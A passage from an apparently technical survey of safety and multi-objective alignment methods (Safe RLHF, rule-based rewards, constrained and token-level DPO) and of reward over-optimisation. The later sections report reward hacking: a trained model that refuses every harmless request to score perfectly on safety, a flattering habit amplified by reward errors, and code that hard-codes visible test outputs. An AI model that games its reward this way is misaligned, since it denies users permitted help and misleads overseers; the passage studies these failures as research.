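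The results for question answering are less decisive. Human judges found fewer factual errors with the three reward models than with one trained on ordinary preferences. But when they judged answers overall, the three-model version won 30.5% of comparisons, lost 24.5%, and tied the rest. That is 61 wins to 49 on 200 questions, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

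The weights gave the developers control over the answers. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 made answers about a quarter shorter, and the share of sentences that the accuracy model passed fell from 81.6% to 76.0%. Lowering it to 0.2 made answers 11% longer and raised the share to 86.0%. Changing one weight affected several qualities at once, because a model that sticks closely to the question draws less on its source passages. Each setting required a separate training run but no new labels.

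The study did not include DPO, and nobody seems to have compared PPO using sentence-level rewards to a DPO method trained on the same annotations.

### A penalty that adjusts during training

Someone has to choose the weights in a weighted sum, and the best weights may change as the model improves. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead sets them through the training process. This work produced Beaver, the model against which helpfulness was measured in the SafeRLHF comparison of DPO and PPO.

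Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model $R$ learned the first ranking and a cost model $C$ the second, with extra training that makes the cost positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The language model then solves a problem with a limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0.$$

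With $d = 3$, for example, the average cost must be −3 or lower. PPO can't enforce a limit directly, so the method turns it into a penalty with an adjustable price, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Training alternates between improving the language model for the current price and changing the price:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C.$$

Dai and colleagues started the second of their three training rounds with $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$. If the model's answers have an average cost of 2, then $J_C = 2 + 3 = 5$, $\ln\lambda$ rises by $0.04 \times 0.5 \times 5 = 0.1$, and $\lambda$ becomes $0.5\,e^{0.1} \approx 0.55$. PPO weights the reward by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the cost's share rises from 33% to 36%. If the next batch has an average cost of −5, then $J_C = -2$ and $\lambda$ falls to about 0.53.

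The size of each step depends on $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ grows faster the longer the model breaks the limit. If the average cost stayed at 2, $\lambda$ would pass 1 on the sixth update and reach about 4.9 on the tenth, giving the cost 83% of the weight. An answer that is unusually helpful but unusually harmful can therefore gain probability early in training and lose it later, without anyone relabelling it.

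GPT-4 compared the results with those of PPO runs that used fixed weights of 0.01 to 100 on the cost. Weights of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adjustable version. Over three rounds, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier doesn't account for all of this drop, because each round also added new labels, and the later rounds added prompts from people who had tried to make the model misbehave.

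The limit applies to the average cost, so a model can meet it despite rare failures. If 99 answers have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 20, the average is −4.75, which meets the limit of −3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also handle images and keeps the same update for $\lambda$.

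### Rules inside the reward

For some aims a developer can write down what a good answer looks like. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI for refusals. They broke a policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model acting as grader reads each new answer and estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that statement $i$ is true. The total reward adds these to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

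$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i.$$

The weights $w_i$ come from ranked examples. For each pair in which answer $a$ should beat answer $b$, the program minimises $\max(0,\, 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a))$, which is zero when $a$'s total is at least 1 higher than $b$'s. Suppose a polite refusal scores 1.0 for helpfulness and a harmful answer scores 2.5. The grader puts the probability of forbidden content at 0.02 for the refusal and 0.95 for the harmful answer. If the weight on forbidden content is −2, the totals are 0.96 for the refusal and 0.60 for the harmful answer, and the loss is 0.64. If the weight is −3, the totals are 0.94 and −0.35, and the loss is zero. A laptop can fit all the weights in a few minutes.

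Mu and colleagues compared three PPO models by having researchers on their team judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The last column is the harmonic mean of the first two.

| Reward used in PPO | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
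| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model struck the best balance between avoiding harm and avoiding needless refusals, but the model trained on human comparisons was the safest. On unsafe prompts from public chat logs, the human-data model avoided forbidden content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the rule-based model. The combined score weights harm and needless refusals equally, so a developer who cares much more about harm might prefer the human-data model. All three models used PPO, so the experiment compares rewards and can't show how the rules would have worked with DPO.

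### Turning the same information into pairs

DPO can use much of this information if the developer converts it into pairs before training. To fit their weights, Mu and colleagues generated four ranked answers for each of about 6,700 prompts. This is the kind of data DPO needs, but they didn't train a DPO model on it.

The simplest conversion merges several labels into one, as Xu and colleagues did when they put safety before helpfulness on SafeRLHF. Their PPO runs used the same merged labels, so PPO's higher helpfulness there can't have come from separate rewards. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses reward and cost models only to build the pairs. For each prompt, the chosen answer is the safe candidate with the lowest product of reward and cost. A candidate with reward 2 and cost −3 scores −6, so it beats a more helpful one with reward 4 and cost −1 and a safer one with reward 0.5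 and cost −8, which each score −4. The product thus favours answers that do reasonably well on both helpfulness and safety.

SafeDPO needs no reward or cost model. Its dataset adds a yes-or-no safety label to each answer in a pair (*Suan*, 2026). According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO swaps the two answers if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, so that the safe answer is always preferred. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, it also adds to the DPO loss a margin that *BSO* describes as a heuristic, because it doesn't follow from the constrained objective. Another method, SACPO, trains the model first for helpfulness and then for safety, which keeps the aims separate but requires two stages.

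One study, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), does compare constrained DPO with PPO. It reports a higher reward for its method than for a Safe RLHF approach under the same safety limit. This is direct evidence that DPO can handle a constraint, though a higher reward doesn't show that people would prefer the answers. The method also needs reward and cost models, so it loses one of DPO's main simplifications.

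For finer detail within an answer, developers can change the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO counts every token of an answer equally, while a token-level version gives each one its own weight $m_t$:

$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \sum_t m_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}.$$

The method that made Mistral 7B safer by emphasising the start of each answer works this way. Step-DPO compares single reasoning steps. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) argues that whole-answer labels can miss unsafe reasoning when the conclusion is safe. Its method, SaLT-DPO, therefore splits each answer into reasoning and final answer and ranks several candidates for each part. With these methods, training can target the faulty part of an answer, as it can with Wu's reward models. There seem to be no direct tests of them against PPO with step-level or sentence-level rewards.

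### Changing the balance during training

Plain DPO still can't change the balance between aims once training has started, because the labels fix it. Suppose answer A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their combined scores are 2 and 1.5, so A should be chosen. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 1 and 2, so B should be chosen. A dataset labelled with $\lambda = 0.5$ teaches the model to prefer A, however harmful the model's answers become during training.

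A developer who has reward and cost models can relabel the pairs automatically and run another round of DPO. The balance between reward and cost changes only between rounds, whereas Safe RLHF can change it at every update. Without such models, changing the balance requires new human labels, or at least new rules for merging the old ones.

The balance may also be adjustable after training. The preference vectors mentioned in the safety comparison do this with both DPO and PPO. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text, without changing its weights. If such methods prove reliable, control during training will matter less.

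### What an explicit reward costs

The extra signals take memory. Safe RLHF estimates advantages for the reward and the cost separately. If it uses a value model for each, a run trains three models and keeps three frozen ones: the reference, reward and cost models. With 7-billion-parameter models, as in the earlier memory example, that takes 210 GB, 50% more than ordinary PPO. Small reward models reduce the overhead. Wu and colleagues estimate that their three reward models added about 1% to training time compared with a single preference reward.

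Labels and rules take work too. Wu's annotators spent about six minutes per question marking errors, the same as ranking four answers, so finer feedback doesn't have to take longer. However, each task needs its own list of faults. Dai and colleagues needed people to label answers in every round and described the financial cost as substantial.

Rule-based rewards need far fewer human labels. Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 answers, to tune the grader's instructions. But the grader has to be accurate, and the largest model they tried as a grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, while the smallest did so 43.8% of the time. They expect the approach to be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where quality is difficult to reduce to rules.

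### How a model exploits its reward

A reward model makes mistakes, and PPO trains the model to produce high-scoring answers even when the scores are wrong. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers share a habit such as flattering the user, and the reward model overrates those answers by one point. By the formula for the ideal model, this error multiplies the odds of the habit by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the habit's share rises only to 2.7%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 99.6%. A small reward error can therefore make a rare habit nearly universal when the KL penalty is weak.

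In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. As optimisation increased, the gold score followed a predictable curve whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

In OpenAI's work on refusals, Mu and colleagues first trained a reward model on data that included only 1% human safety comparisons. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal marked as bad, so the data held about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model then scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. PPO exploited this, and the trained model refused every harmless request in the test set while achieving a perfect safety score. The developers fixed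 the data by adding bad refusals from a list of about 50.

More detailed rewards create more places for such errors, as in the GRPO run whose accuracy collapsed when a process reward model scored its steps. Replacing a learned reward with a check removes the reward model's mistakes, but the check can still have loopholes. For instance, if a programming task has only a few visible tests, a program could pass them by returning the expected outputs without solving the problem.

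### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO also has this problem, even though it has no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), whose first author also led the original DPO paper, used DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It tested seven values of $\beta$ for each loss, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human ones.

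With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference. When the KL divergence could grow large, models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. Tang and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall in offline IPO. IPO was less prone to the decline than the other two, probably because its loss stops widening the gap between answers once that gap reaches a set size.

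The curve Gao's team had found for reward models fitted these results as well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here the win rate replaces the gold score, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at $d \approx 2.7$, a divergence of about 7.4, and the gain falls to zero at a divergence of about 55. The exact shape is uncertain, because a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted almost as well.

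The 1-billion-parameter model performed much worse than the larger two, which counts against the advice to use DPO for small models. It began to decline almost immediately and moved further from the reference at the same settings. Its implied reward also tracked answer length more closely, which suggests that a weak model learns the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected answers. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline.

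In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that the problem persists in safety training. They report severe overfitting and trace it partly to models learning one answer in a pair better than the other. Their version of DPO adjusts how strongly training pushes on each answer, and they report that it improves safety while leaving general abilities roughly intact.

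With a separate reward model, a developer can at least look for the fault. Mu's team could plot their reward model's scores for refusals and see that they were too high. A developer can also compute DPO's implied reward, but it changes with every update. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither its accuracy at ranking answers nor the DPO loss had any clear relation to the win rate. Someone training with DPO therefore has to sample answers at several points during the run and judge them directly. Developers using PPO need such tests too, since Mu's team noticed the refusals only after the run had finished.
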